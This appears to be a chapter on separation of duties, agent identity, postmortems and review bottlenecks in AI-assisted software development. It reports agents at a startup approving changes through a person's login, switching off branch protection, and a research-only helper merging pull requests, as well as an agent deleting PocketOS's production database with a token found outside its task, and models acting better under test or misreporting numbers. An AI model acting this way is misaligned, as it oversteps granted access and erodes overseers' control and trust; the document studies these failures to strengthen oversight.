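The rule is much older than software. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, explains it with the example of a company cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, so all three would have to conspire to pay out money dishonestly. Sandhu proposed a system that records with each voucher who did each step. If Tom prepares a voucher and later tries to issue the cheque for it, the system blocks him, though he can still issue cheques for other clerks' vouchers. Code review usually applies the rule in the same way, to each change separately.

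The rule has two aims, preventing fraud and catching errors, and they require different things of the second person. Suppose a developer at the online shop wants to send customers' refunds to a private bank account. A colleague who has to approve the change is an obstacle as long as the developer doesn't control them. Even a colleague who reads only some changes closely is a risk to the developer, who can't know which ones. To catch an honest mistake, even a trustworthy colleague has to read that particular change and know enough about refunds to notice what is wrong.

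Both aims depend on each account representing one person. On a paper voucher, a signature identifies the approver, and Sandhu wrote that an automated system must record users' identities "with guaranteed correctness". A GitHub approval records an account, a revision (one exact version of the code), a verdict and a time. Someone with two accounts could approve their own work. Agents cause the opposite problem, because a person and several agents may share one account.

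People often share their accounts with agents for convenience. According to *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it has quickly become common for people to give their own credentials to agents. People also run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, which lets an agent impersonate them. It is then hard to prove whether the person or the agent did something.

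Platforms enforce the rule by comparing accounts. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced an option to prevent the person who started a release from also approving it. Until then, required reviewers could approve releases they had started themselves. The option would not stop an agent that started a release from one developer's account and approved it from another's.

### The Bashi AI study

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often agents approved changes through a person's account at Bashi AI, a London startup whose product drafts credit memos from borrowers' financial documents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients had asked how it protected those documents. It planned to show the auditor its approval records as evidence that a second person had accepted every change. Manji is the company's technical lead and manages the other two engineers.

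The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and the rest came from Manji's own account, where agents produced nearly all the pull requests.

Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. Some sessions wrote code, others tracked the work and merged finished changes, and others reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. They all used Manji's GitHub login, which also had permission to change the rules that protected the codebase. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

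The gate covered the main branch, which is the shared version of the code, and the branch that feeds the live product. A pull request needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing required check to enter either branch. Instead of relying on GitHub's enforcement, Manji used a program that fetched the reviews and test runs for each merge and checked whether both conditions had been met before the merge, on the exact revision merged. The results below exclude routine updates by a bot.

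| Period in 2026 | Merges | Merges that met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September, when administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, when the rule applied with exceptions | 59 | 41 |
| 3 to 16 October, with full enforcement, main branch only | 263 | 263 |

An auditor who looked only at the last row would find nothing wrong. But Manji also had transcripts of the agents' sessions from 14 September onwards, and could match the commands in them to the approvals on GitHub.

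For 192 of the 263 merges, the approval came from an engineer's account, nearly always for a change that Manji's agents had submitted. The other 71 (27%) were changes from the engineers' accounts, and an agent submitted the only valid approval for each through Manji's account. At least 57 of these 71 changes also had markers of an agent's involvement in the code. GitHub's records show an engineer proposing each change and the technical lead accepting it, but agents may have done both.

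Manji had intended the process to work this way. From 28 September onwards, agents used Manji's account to approve 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and no approvals of their pull requests from that account were submitted by hand. The agents usually used a script that approved a change only if all the automated checks on that revision had passed. Agents also carried out nearly all the merges.

### What the records could not show

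The table sets out what Manji could establish about a change that went through the lead's account.

| Step | What the records show | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agents' markers, and often the session that opened the pull request | How much of the code an agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | The agent's own review, in its transcript | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
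| Submitting the approval | The account and the session | |
| Merging it | The account and usually the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

Separation of duties exists to control the decision to accept a change, and that decision is the only step for which Manji had no evidence. The 71 approvals therefore do not prove that 71 human decisions were missing. In some cases, Manji had made the decision and an agent passed it on. In others, Manji left the decision to an agent told to review the change as an adversary would. Manji did not record which approvals were which, so nobody can now tell how many there were of each kind.

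The engineers' 192 approvals don't prove that a human read the changes carefully either. Manji had no transcripts from their machines, but asked both engineers how they worked. One said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post. Both engineers rated the statement that they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. This engineer gave it 3 out of 5 and the other gave it 4.

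Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran a test that had passed in CI, and it failed three times out of five. The same engineer approved two other changes on one condition. Manji's account merged both with the condition unmet, because GitHub counts a conditional approval like any other.

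By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where an auditor would probably sample them. Manji expects an auditor to treat the approvals of those changes as the technical lead's own, and plans to disclose in the company's system description that agents submitted the approvals. No auditor has yet examined the evidence.

The study covers one company, and full enforcement had lasted only two weeks when the study ended. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. The engineers were answering questions from their own manager. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. The 27% therefore cannot be used to estimate how common such approvals are elsewhere, but the underlying weakness could arise wherever agents use people's logins.

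### Agents that could switch off the gate

The login that let Manji's agents approve changes also let them suspend the approval rule. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its helper agents, and restored it after a little over two hours. Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the requirement ten seconds later.

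From 30 September the company was carrying out an emergency security repair, during which scripts repeatedly turned enforcement off just before a merge and back on just after. With enforcement off, no other check stopped four changes that a faulty script had wrongly recorded as passing their tests. In the five days before full enforcement, 18 merges lacked a valid prior approval. Fourteen of them were validly approved afterwards, and four never were.

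Most of these were deliberate exceptions under a recorded emergency, so they are not evidence of agents defying their instructions. But agents issued every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, which would not show changes made on GitHub's website. The company's plan did not include GitHub's own log of past settings, so Manji had to reconstruct the history partly from a change log that agents had helped to write and that contained the false test results.

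The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces guidance from NIST's catalogue of security controls that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. The arrangement at Bashi conflicted with this guidance, because agents worked under the access rules, could change them, and helped keep the record of the changes.

On 14 October an agent had a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the one below. In 58 seconds it merged the upper seven downwards, into working branches that the gate didn't cover. Each merge changed the next pull request in line, so the agent merged six of them on approvals for an older revision, before tests of the new one had started. The company's rules allowed this, and the combined change still needed a new approval and a passing check before it could enter the main branch. But GitHub's history attributes all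 seven merges to the technical lead, although the agent made them.

In August, a session started a helper agent to do research, with instructions to report and take no action, but the helper merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. In September and October, the team wrote down 45 standing corrections for its agents. Only three were fully enforced by a mechanism, and 35 were only instructions, like the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored.

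Manji argues that agents created no new kind of failure in separation of duties. People shared passwords and administrators overrode rules long before agents existed. But people would probably override a rule less often if they had to log in, lift the rule, merge and restore it by hand than if a script did it all in ten seconds.

### Two parties or one

Giving every agent its own account would make it clear who did what, but not who counts as a second party. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair the shop's gift-card fault, reads the result and approves it. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is a second party, but if it counts as a tool, the developer is approving their own work.

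The answer greatly affects how well people appear to review agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mainly analyses what practitioners have written online about code review, but it begins with records from 2,860 public GitHub projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. The table gives the average share of a project's merged pull requests that people reviewed in each way.

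| Who reviewed the change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or, for an agent's change, the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If an agent is treated as a tool, the person who invoked it is the author, and someone else reviewed 25.4% of agents' changes, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is treated as the author, the person who invoked it counts as a second person, and the share for agents rises to 65.5%. The same data can therefore support the claim that independent review is about half as common for agents' changes as for people's, or the claim that it is more common.

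Agarwal and colleagues accept that both readings are defensible. They counted who took part in the discussion of a change, which is little evidence of how closely anyone read it. They identified agents from traces such as account and branch names, so some of the changes they classed as human probably contain AI-written code.

Across all projects combined, the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the share for people's changes, about 14%. The averages in the table are higher because they cover the whole period and give small projects the same weight as large ones. Review by the requester alone declined much less, so although more of agents' work now gets human review, the reviewer is often the person who asked for the work.

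Whether the requester counts as a second party depends on which of the two aims of separation of duties is considered. For catching errors, the requester at least partly counts, because a developer who didn't write the code may spot a slip in the arithmetic. But a developer who wrongly told the agent that gift cards can pay for delivery will probably approve code that makes the same mistake. A colleague who knows the shop's rules would be more likely to catch it.

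For the purpose of preventing fraud, the requester and the agent are one party. A developer who wants to divert refunds could ask an agent to write the code, then approve it themselves. The agent might refuse, but the developer could break the task into innocent-looking pieces or try another agent. This is even easier on GitHub, because a developer can add code to the agent's pull request by hand. If the requester's approval counted, anyone could get their own code into the product by putting it in a pull request under an agent's name.

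GitHub takes the stricter view. Under the rule in its *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asks Copilot for a change cannot supply the required approval for it. During the agent's public preview in 2025, GitHub did not let requesters approve such changes at all. They can now record an approval, which does not meet the requirement but may be a useful sign that they have read the change.

The rule works because Copilot has its own identity and GitHub can identify who gave it the task. The rule does not protect against an agent that uses a colleague's login. At Bashi, the engineers' accounts opened the 71 pull requests and a different account approved them, so a rule against self-approval could not catch them.

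SLSA is a voluntary standard that sets levels of assurance for how organizations produce software. At the highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to each change to a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human with authority to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. So if an agent submits the gift-card repair under its own identity, two people have to review it, but one of them can be the person who requested the repair.

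SLSA's rule is stricter than GitHub's in one respect. If a codebase requires one approval, GitHub's rule requires only that a single colleague approve Copilot's change, even if the requester never looked at it. SLSA would also require the requester or a third person to agree. But if the agent submits the change under the requester's account, the requester would appear to be the uploader, and one colleague's approval would seem to be enough.

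SLSA allows organizations to exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates a project's libraries, if it acts in explicitly defined contexts and nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. A general coding agent would be a poor fit, since one person's instructions can change what it does from one task to the next. SLSA also requires controls to be continuous. If an organization adds code to a branch while a control is off, it must restart its claim to that control. Bashi would have had to do so after each merge made with the approval rule suspended.

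Sandhu considered an early version of this problem, in which a program decides whether to approve a voucher. Some people argued that one program could then prepare the voucher, approve it and issue the cheque, as long as the programmer was not the person who ran it. Sandhu disagreed and wanted three programs, with no programmer able to modify all of them, so that the separation would apply to the people who controlled the programs.

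By the same reasoning, two agents could provide some protection against fraud if different people controlled them. Bashi's 71 merges may have had this protection, because an engineer who wanted to sneak a change through the gate would have had to get it past Manji's agent. The protection would have been lost if one person had written the instructions for both agents. Using two agents also does little to catch errors if both tend to miss the same ones.

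### Keeping approval with people

Manji proposes four main remedies for a team whose control depends on a person's judgment: separate identities for agents, approvals that count only if they come from people, protection settings that only people can change, and a record of who made each decision.

Separate identities make the record more accurate. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The shop's history would then show that an agent had opened the gift-card repair at a named developer's request. GitHub now lets organizations count approvals from Copilot, but Copilot submits them under its own name, so an auditor can tell them from a colleague's.

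An identity does not limit what an agent can approve, though. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval for every change. Agents could still comment and recommend approval, but their approvals would not meet this requirement.

This fails if an agent can use a code owner's login. An early version of SLSA defined strong authentication as a method that can be traced to a specific person and resists account theft, for example by using a hardware security key. But an agent on the same computer may be able to use the account once the owner has logged in, so the owner's approval has to come from somewhere the agent cannot reach.

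At Bashi, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests in under three weeks, or about five a day. Manji could almost certainly have submitted those approvals personally. Reading every change would have taken much longer, and a rule about accounts cannot ensure that anyone does it. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests from agents learn to click "allow" without thinking. Manji recommends that a team state what an approval means, such as whether the approver read every line or only checked an agent's findings and accepted the change.

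Letting only people change the protection settings would have prevented the agents from lifting enforcement for individual merges. An agent could still use its login to write code, submit changes and merge those that had passed the gate. In an emergency, a person would have to suspend the rule and give a reason, which would take longer than ten seconds but leave better evidence.

A record of who decided is the hardest of the four to get right. If an agent writes "approved on the lead's instruction" in a review, that is only the agent's own statement. The record is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. The simplest such record is the person's own approval, given from an account that no agent can use.

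Coding tools do not reliably supply such a record. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation and contract terms of GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a feature that evaluates a pull request against the customer's criteria and then approves it. The approval has the same form whether a person or the software made the judgment. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change.

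None of the documents that Farrag and Saber collected describes a record showing that a user did the checking the terms require. The products may still keep such records without documenting them. Other readers of the same pages refuted five of the study's eight original claims that something was undocumented.

No official standard for agents' identities exists yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a NIST project on the subject, with software development as one possible use. It asks how an organization could tie an agent's identity to a person's, and later prove that a person authorized what the agent did. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre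 in charge, has published a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments. It has not yet produced the practical guide it planned.

Bashi had tested none of the four remedies. Only one of the eight measures on Manji's checklist for other teams was in place during the study. That measure, which concerned testing, has the merge script read the result of the required check on the exact revision instead of a potentially misleading summary. Manji had also run the program that rechecks the gate, but only once, for the study. Another software project gave its agent a separate identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Manji planned to do the same, and to reserve approvals and protection settings for people, before the auditor arrived. Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still using Manji's account.

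## Blameless postmortems and who answers for an agent's mistake

When a fault gets past review, tests and staged releases, the organization has to repair the damage and try to prevent a recurrence. Many software teams use a blameless postmortem for this. It depends more than the other controls do on whoever made the change, because that person has to explain what they did and why it seemed right. An agent can produce such an explanation, but it is hard to know whether it is true.

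### Why software teams stopped looking for culprits

John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, first published an influential account of the practice, Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, in 2012. Allspaw rejects what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that an organization can eliminate errors by removing the people who make them. An engineer who expects a reprimand leaves out the details that would explain the failure. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, hidden faults remain, and eventually another engineer runs into them.

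Etsy therefore let engineers describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw happen, and what they had expected and assumed. The premise is that their actions made sense to them at the time. Allspaw quotes Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, who says accidents happen because people believe that what is about to happen is impossible, has nothing to do with what they are doing, or is a risk worth taking. The technician at Knight Capital who missed one server out of eight presumably thought the job was finished. An automatic comparison of the eight servers would have caught the omission, while telling the next technician to be careful would have done little.

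Google follows the same reasoning in its handbook on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to limit it, its causes and the follow-up actions. Those who write one assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any data loss or intervention by the on-call engineer. Senior engineers check that the draft examines the causes in enough depth, and the team then shares it widely.

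A Google engineer released a change that took down a critical service, but reversed it quickly, so the outage lasted only four minutes. The engineer received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company meeting. Google says its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures, and it is judging its own practice.

Professional discipline deals with the individual. The Texas licensing board can revoke a grossly negligent engineer's licence, which protects the public from that engineer's next project but doesn't change the conditions behind the mistake. A blameless postmortem changes those conditions and keeps the engineer at work. A field can use both licensing and blameless postmortems. Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics, where doctors and pilots need licences. Allspaw calls the balance between safety and accountability "just culture",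 and at Etsy the people who did the work helped show where unacceptable behaviour began. Blameless postmortems assume good intentions, which would have been a mistake with Jia Tan, who deliberately put the backdoor in xz.

Engineers still have duties after a blameless postmortem. Allspaw expects those who made a mistake to help design the repairs and teach colleagues how to avoid it, since they know the most about it. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, which followed a session with Allspaw, calls this approach "forward-looking accountability".

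### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, identified the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Gizmochina reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched the codebase without asking what to do, found an access token in a separate file, and used it to delete a storage volume. The token had been created for an unrelated task, managing web domains, according to PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*.

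The volume held both PocketOS's live data and its backups, so a single command erased both. The outage lasted 30 hours, but it is less clear how much data PocketOS lost permanently. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Railway, the hosting company, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that full reconstruction would probably take weeks.

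Allspaw distinguishes a "first story", in which human error causes a failure, from a "second story", in which the error results from weaknesses deeper in the organization. People told both kinds about PocketOS. The entry in the OECD's incident database attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)). Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's interface let one call delete a volume and its backups without confirmation, and its tokens had broad permissions that extended from the test environment to the live one. Crane had an interest in stressing a supplier's faults over his own company's, but these weaknesses would have been just as dangerous if an employee had been doing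 the work.

Suppose an employee had found the same token and deleted the same volume. The table compares the two postmortems.

| Part of the postmortem | If an employee deleted the volume | If an agent deleted it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The employee's memory, checked against Railway's logs | The session transcript, if the team kept it, and the same logs |
| Why it seemed reasonable | An interview | Whatever the agent wrote before the deletion, its later explanation, and trials in a copy of the environment |
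| Why it was possible | A powerful token in a file, no confirmation step, backups stored with live data | The same |
| Repairs | Narrower tokens, a confirmation step, backups stored elsewhere | The same |
| What the author remembers | Probably a great deal | Possibly nothing |

The repairs are the same whether a person or an agent made the mistake, because none of them depends on who typed the command. This supports the ordinary-contributor thesis. The difficulty with an agent is finding out why it acted and making the lesson last.

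### Can an agent explain what it did?

An agent's transcript lists its commands in order, so it is better evidence of what the agent did than an employee's memory is of their own actions. It may not show what the agent expected or assumed. If the agent wrote before the deletion that the volume belonged only to the test environment, investigators have some evidence of its mistake. The confession it wrote afterwards is weaker evidence. TechSpot reports that the agent admitted guessing instead of checking, running a destructive command that nobody had requested, and not understanding how Railway's volumes worked across environments. This is plausible, but anyone could have written it after reading the transcript.

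Employees also reconstruct their motives after the event, and Allspaw warns that hindsight distorts how everyone judges past decisions. With an agent, a team can at least run the same model a hundred times in a copy of the environment and count how often it deletes the volume. But if the true rate is one in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that no trial will reproduce the deletion. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognizes a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did.

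An agent has no job to lose, so the main reason for blamelessness doesn't apply to it directly. But it can still be dishonest, as Fable 5.2 was when it misreported numbers.

Fear of blame still affects the people around the agent. Somebody created the PocketOS token, and somebody left it in a file the agent could read. At a company that punished such lapses, an employee might say only that the AI had gone rogue. Crane could publish a long account partly because, as the founder, he had no manager to fear.

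Agents can also help investigate incidents, including their own. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses its models for this. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the company, found them extremely good at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation. At PocketOS, the logs would show the deletion command, but someone would still have to ask why a token for managing domains could delete a database.

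Some people also want agents to respond to incidents. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes that agents handle alerts and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software incidents, compares this proposal to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built. The proposal would also affect which incidents a team examines. Google's triggers for a postmortem include an intervention by the engineer on call, such as reversing a release. If an agent reverses the release instead and the team counts only human interventions, nobody may ask what went wrong.

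### How agents retain lessons

An employee who had deleted the PocketOS database would probably be careful with tokens for years. An agent may not remember the incident, so the team has to put the lesson into instructions, tests or permissions.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have written down many such lessons. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel's documentation, requires an agent looking for bugs to read the whole process documentation, not just passages it finds by keyword. For any bug that isn't trivial, the agent must try to build a demonstration that the bug is real. It must also write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not test. According to the document, these rules are needed because maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". Levin, the kernel developer who drafted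 the original version, edited the project's README to direct AI tools to the document.

An instruction works only if the agent reads and follows it. By its own account, the PocketOS agent broke rules it had been given, and 35 of the Bashi AI team's 45 standing corrections to agents existed only as text. A test is stronger. PocketOS could, for instance, add a required check that fails whenever a change puts an access token in the codebase. Permissions are stronger still, because an agent can't delete volumes with a token that lacks that permission, even if it forgets or ignores its instructions.

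Replacing the agent is another option, and it makes more sense than dismissing an employee. Google's handbook says that "You can't 'fix' people", but a supplier can retrain a model and a customer can switch to another. If one model deletes data in trials ten times as often as its rival, choosing the rival is a repair to the system, and it doesn't make colleagues afraid to speak up. But if PocketOS had changed models and left the token where it was, it would have fixed only part of the problem.

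A lesson from a postmortem, like one from code review, reaches all of a team's agents at once when it is in a shared instruction file. It doesn't reach agents at other companies unless the supplier changes the model or the tool.

Faults can also reach many agents at once. Suppose 1,000 developers each have an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding how a hosting company's volumes work. About ten will misunderstand it, and rarely more than 20. If each developer instead uses an agent running the same model, and the model has a 1% chance of the same misunderstanding, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 agents have it. Real agents fall in between, since their output varies and they work from different instructions. A postmortem on one agent's mistake should therefore include a search for the same mistake in other work by the same model.

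### Who signs for an agent's change

An agent cannot be sued, struck off or shamed, so someone else has to answer for its work. Suppliers tend to pass this responsibility to the customer, as Cursor does in its terms. The Linux kernel has one of the clearest rules for assigning it to an individual.

Every change to the kernel (a patch) carries a "Signed-off-by" line. The contributor uses it to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The documentation forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing requirements, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug must give its report to that person and never send anything itself.

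An agent is therefore not an ordinary contributor to the kernel. The person who signs is more like the engineer who seals the plans in a Texas design office, though the kernel project sets no examination and has no licence to revoke. A careless submitter mainly risks losing the maintainers' trust.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 summit where kernel maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable. The maintainers also wanted contributors to disclose AI help, and the resulting document required an "Assisted-by" line that at first named the model. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, later recalled on the project's mailing list that one reason was to let developers find the patches a model had helped to write if it proved prone to certain security flaws. Corbet did not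 know whether this would ever be useful.

The line disclosing AI use could not have been very reliable. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in a nearly finished version of Linux carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much wider, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Linus Torvalds (2026), who created Linux, had argued in January that such documentation is for people acting in good faith, because careless submitters would never label their patches. Jeff Layton (2026), another kernel developer, said in July that nobody was sure why the project collected the information.

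At their summit in Prague on October 8, 2026, the maintainers decided to drop the line, and the current documentation no longer includes it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. That is a real loss for postmortems, but most AI-assisted patches lacked the label, so investigators would have had a very incomplete list.

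Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should still disclose substantial AI help in the patch description. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore goes a little too far. The same story reports that in October Torvalds submitted patches for which Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction. Few people are better qualified to sign a kernel patch than Torvalds, but independent reviewers still found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order.

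Other projects restrict agents further. System76 has banned AI-generated content from its COSMIC desktop, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026). In the kernel itself, Greg Kroah-Hartman announced in August 2026 that he would reject AI-generated patches to the "staging" area, which holds unfinished drivers, except for confirmed fixes to real vulnerabilities. He keeps simple tasks there for beginners to learn from, according to the Russian news report *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), so the ban doesn't depend on the quality of the agents' patches.

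### Answering for code nobody could have read

A signature identifies who answers for a change, but that person may not have been able to prevent the fault. Suppose a developer's agents produce 5,000 changed lines a day. McIntosh and colleagues found that one release had more defects where people approved code faster than 200 lines an hour. At 200 lines an hour, the developer would need 25 hours to read a day's output. If the developer signs anyway and something breaks, the signature only identifies whom to blame. The employer has already had the extra output, and the supplier is protected by its terms.

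Such a rule may also encourage the concealment that blameless postmortems are meant to prevent. Linuxiac reports that some kernel contributors deliberately left out the "Assisted-by" line, but not why they did. Maintainers may give AI-generated work extra scrutiny or a lower priority, which is a reason not to disclose it.

One answer, from the kernel's guidelines, is that nobody should sign such a change. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they submit work they can't understand or defend, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. This responsibility limits how much a person submits. The rule suits a project where maintainers are free to refuse patches, but it helps less if a manager expects 5,000 lines a day.

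Another reply is that people can reasonably answer for work they directed, even if they did not check every line, as a Texas engineer answers for subordinates' drawings. A developer could answer for what an agent had access to, which tests its changes had to pass and how far a faulty release could spread. Nobody at PocketOS could have stopped the deletion in the nine seconds it took, but someone could have restricted the token months earlier. On this view, those who controlled the token and the backups, including some people at Railway, answer for the deletion.

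Answering for a mistake also does not have to mean punishment. In Allspaw's sense of accountability, whoever signed the change would explain the incident, help repair the damage and make sure the lesson was built into a test or a permission. This is useful even if they could not have foreseen the fault. They would need time to do it, and enough authority to restrict the agent.

The objection is strongest where an employer makes someone sign without letting them refuse. A licensed engineer who is told to seal plans prepared outside their control can cite a professional code that forbids it, but a developer who is told to sign an agent's work without reading it has no such protection unless the employer has adopted a rule like the kernel's and accepts the delays it causes.

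## When agents produce more changes than people can review

A developer who refuses to sign code they haven't read protects the codebase, but unread changes pile up. The wait for review depends mainly on how close the workload is to the reviewers' capacity, and it can grow suddenly.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this. Suppose changes arrive at random, on average λ a day, and join a single queue. Reviewers can get through μ a day on average, with some reviews taking much longer than others. As long as λ is below μ, the average time in days from submission to decision is:

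average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

If the online shop's reviewers can handle 50 changes a day, the formula gives these results:

| Changes arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 day |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 day |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day |
| 60 | 120% | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 10 a day |

Increasing arrivals from 40 to 49 a day, a rise of less than a quarter, makes the wait ten times as long. At 60 arrivals a day, the shop would have about 200 unreviewed changes after 20 working days.

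Reviewers also send changes back, and each revised change joins the queue again. If they return a share *p* of everything they read, the average time, not counting the author's revisions, becomes:

average time = 1 / (μ(1 − *p*) − λ)

With 40 new changes a day, returning 10% of them doubles the average time to 0.2 day. Returning 18% raises it to a full day, and at 20% the reviewers can no longer keep up. Poor drafts can therefore overload a team even if the number of new changes stays the same. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a slower version of this loop, in which unnoticed defects lead months later to bug fixes that also need review.

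At a very large company, the problem is staffing. Anthropic merged roughly 30,000 changes a day in September 2026. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people reviewing full time. If developers reviewed for eight hours a week alongside their other work, the company would need 3,125 of them. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read only about 33 lines in ten minutes.

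A team that falls behind on reviews can let changes wait, read them less closely, merge some without review, or accept fewer of them, and there is evidence of teams doing each of these.

### Longer waits

The most detailed evidence on delay comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover code submissions, calendars, the use of AI tools, and tasks in Jira, a program for managing work. Firms adopted agents at different times, so the economists could compare those that had just adopted them with those that had not. The comparison is sound only if both groups would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials delay adoption much longer at some firms than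 at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth.

The November 2026 version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) gives the paper's main estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Jira issues resolved | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
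| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

Resolved Jira issues measure finished work, because an issue counts as resolved once its code is in live use. In the August version, which used an earlier dataset, the increase in resolved issues was not statistically significant. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were finishing bigger tasks rather than more tasks, and found no sign that they were.

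Both the number of changes and the quality of drafts seem to have slowed review. The queue formula predicts a longer wait for a reviewer when more changes arrive. But the extra comments and longer active review suggest that drafts also needed more correction, and the August version reports that reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. The size of changes explains little of this, since lines of code and pull requests grew at similar rates, making the average pull request only about 6% longer. Returned drafts also take up reviewers' time, so poor quality may account for part of the longer wait.

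Stricter rules are another possible cause. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Such a rule would slow approvals even if the drafts were no worse than before.

A company with too many good changes to review could add reviewers, but one with too many poor drafts would do better to make authors check their work. Adding reviewers is difficult because they need to know the code. At the firms in the study, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Even so, Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding at these firms fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%.

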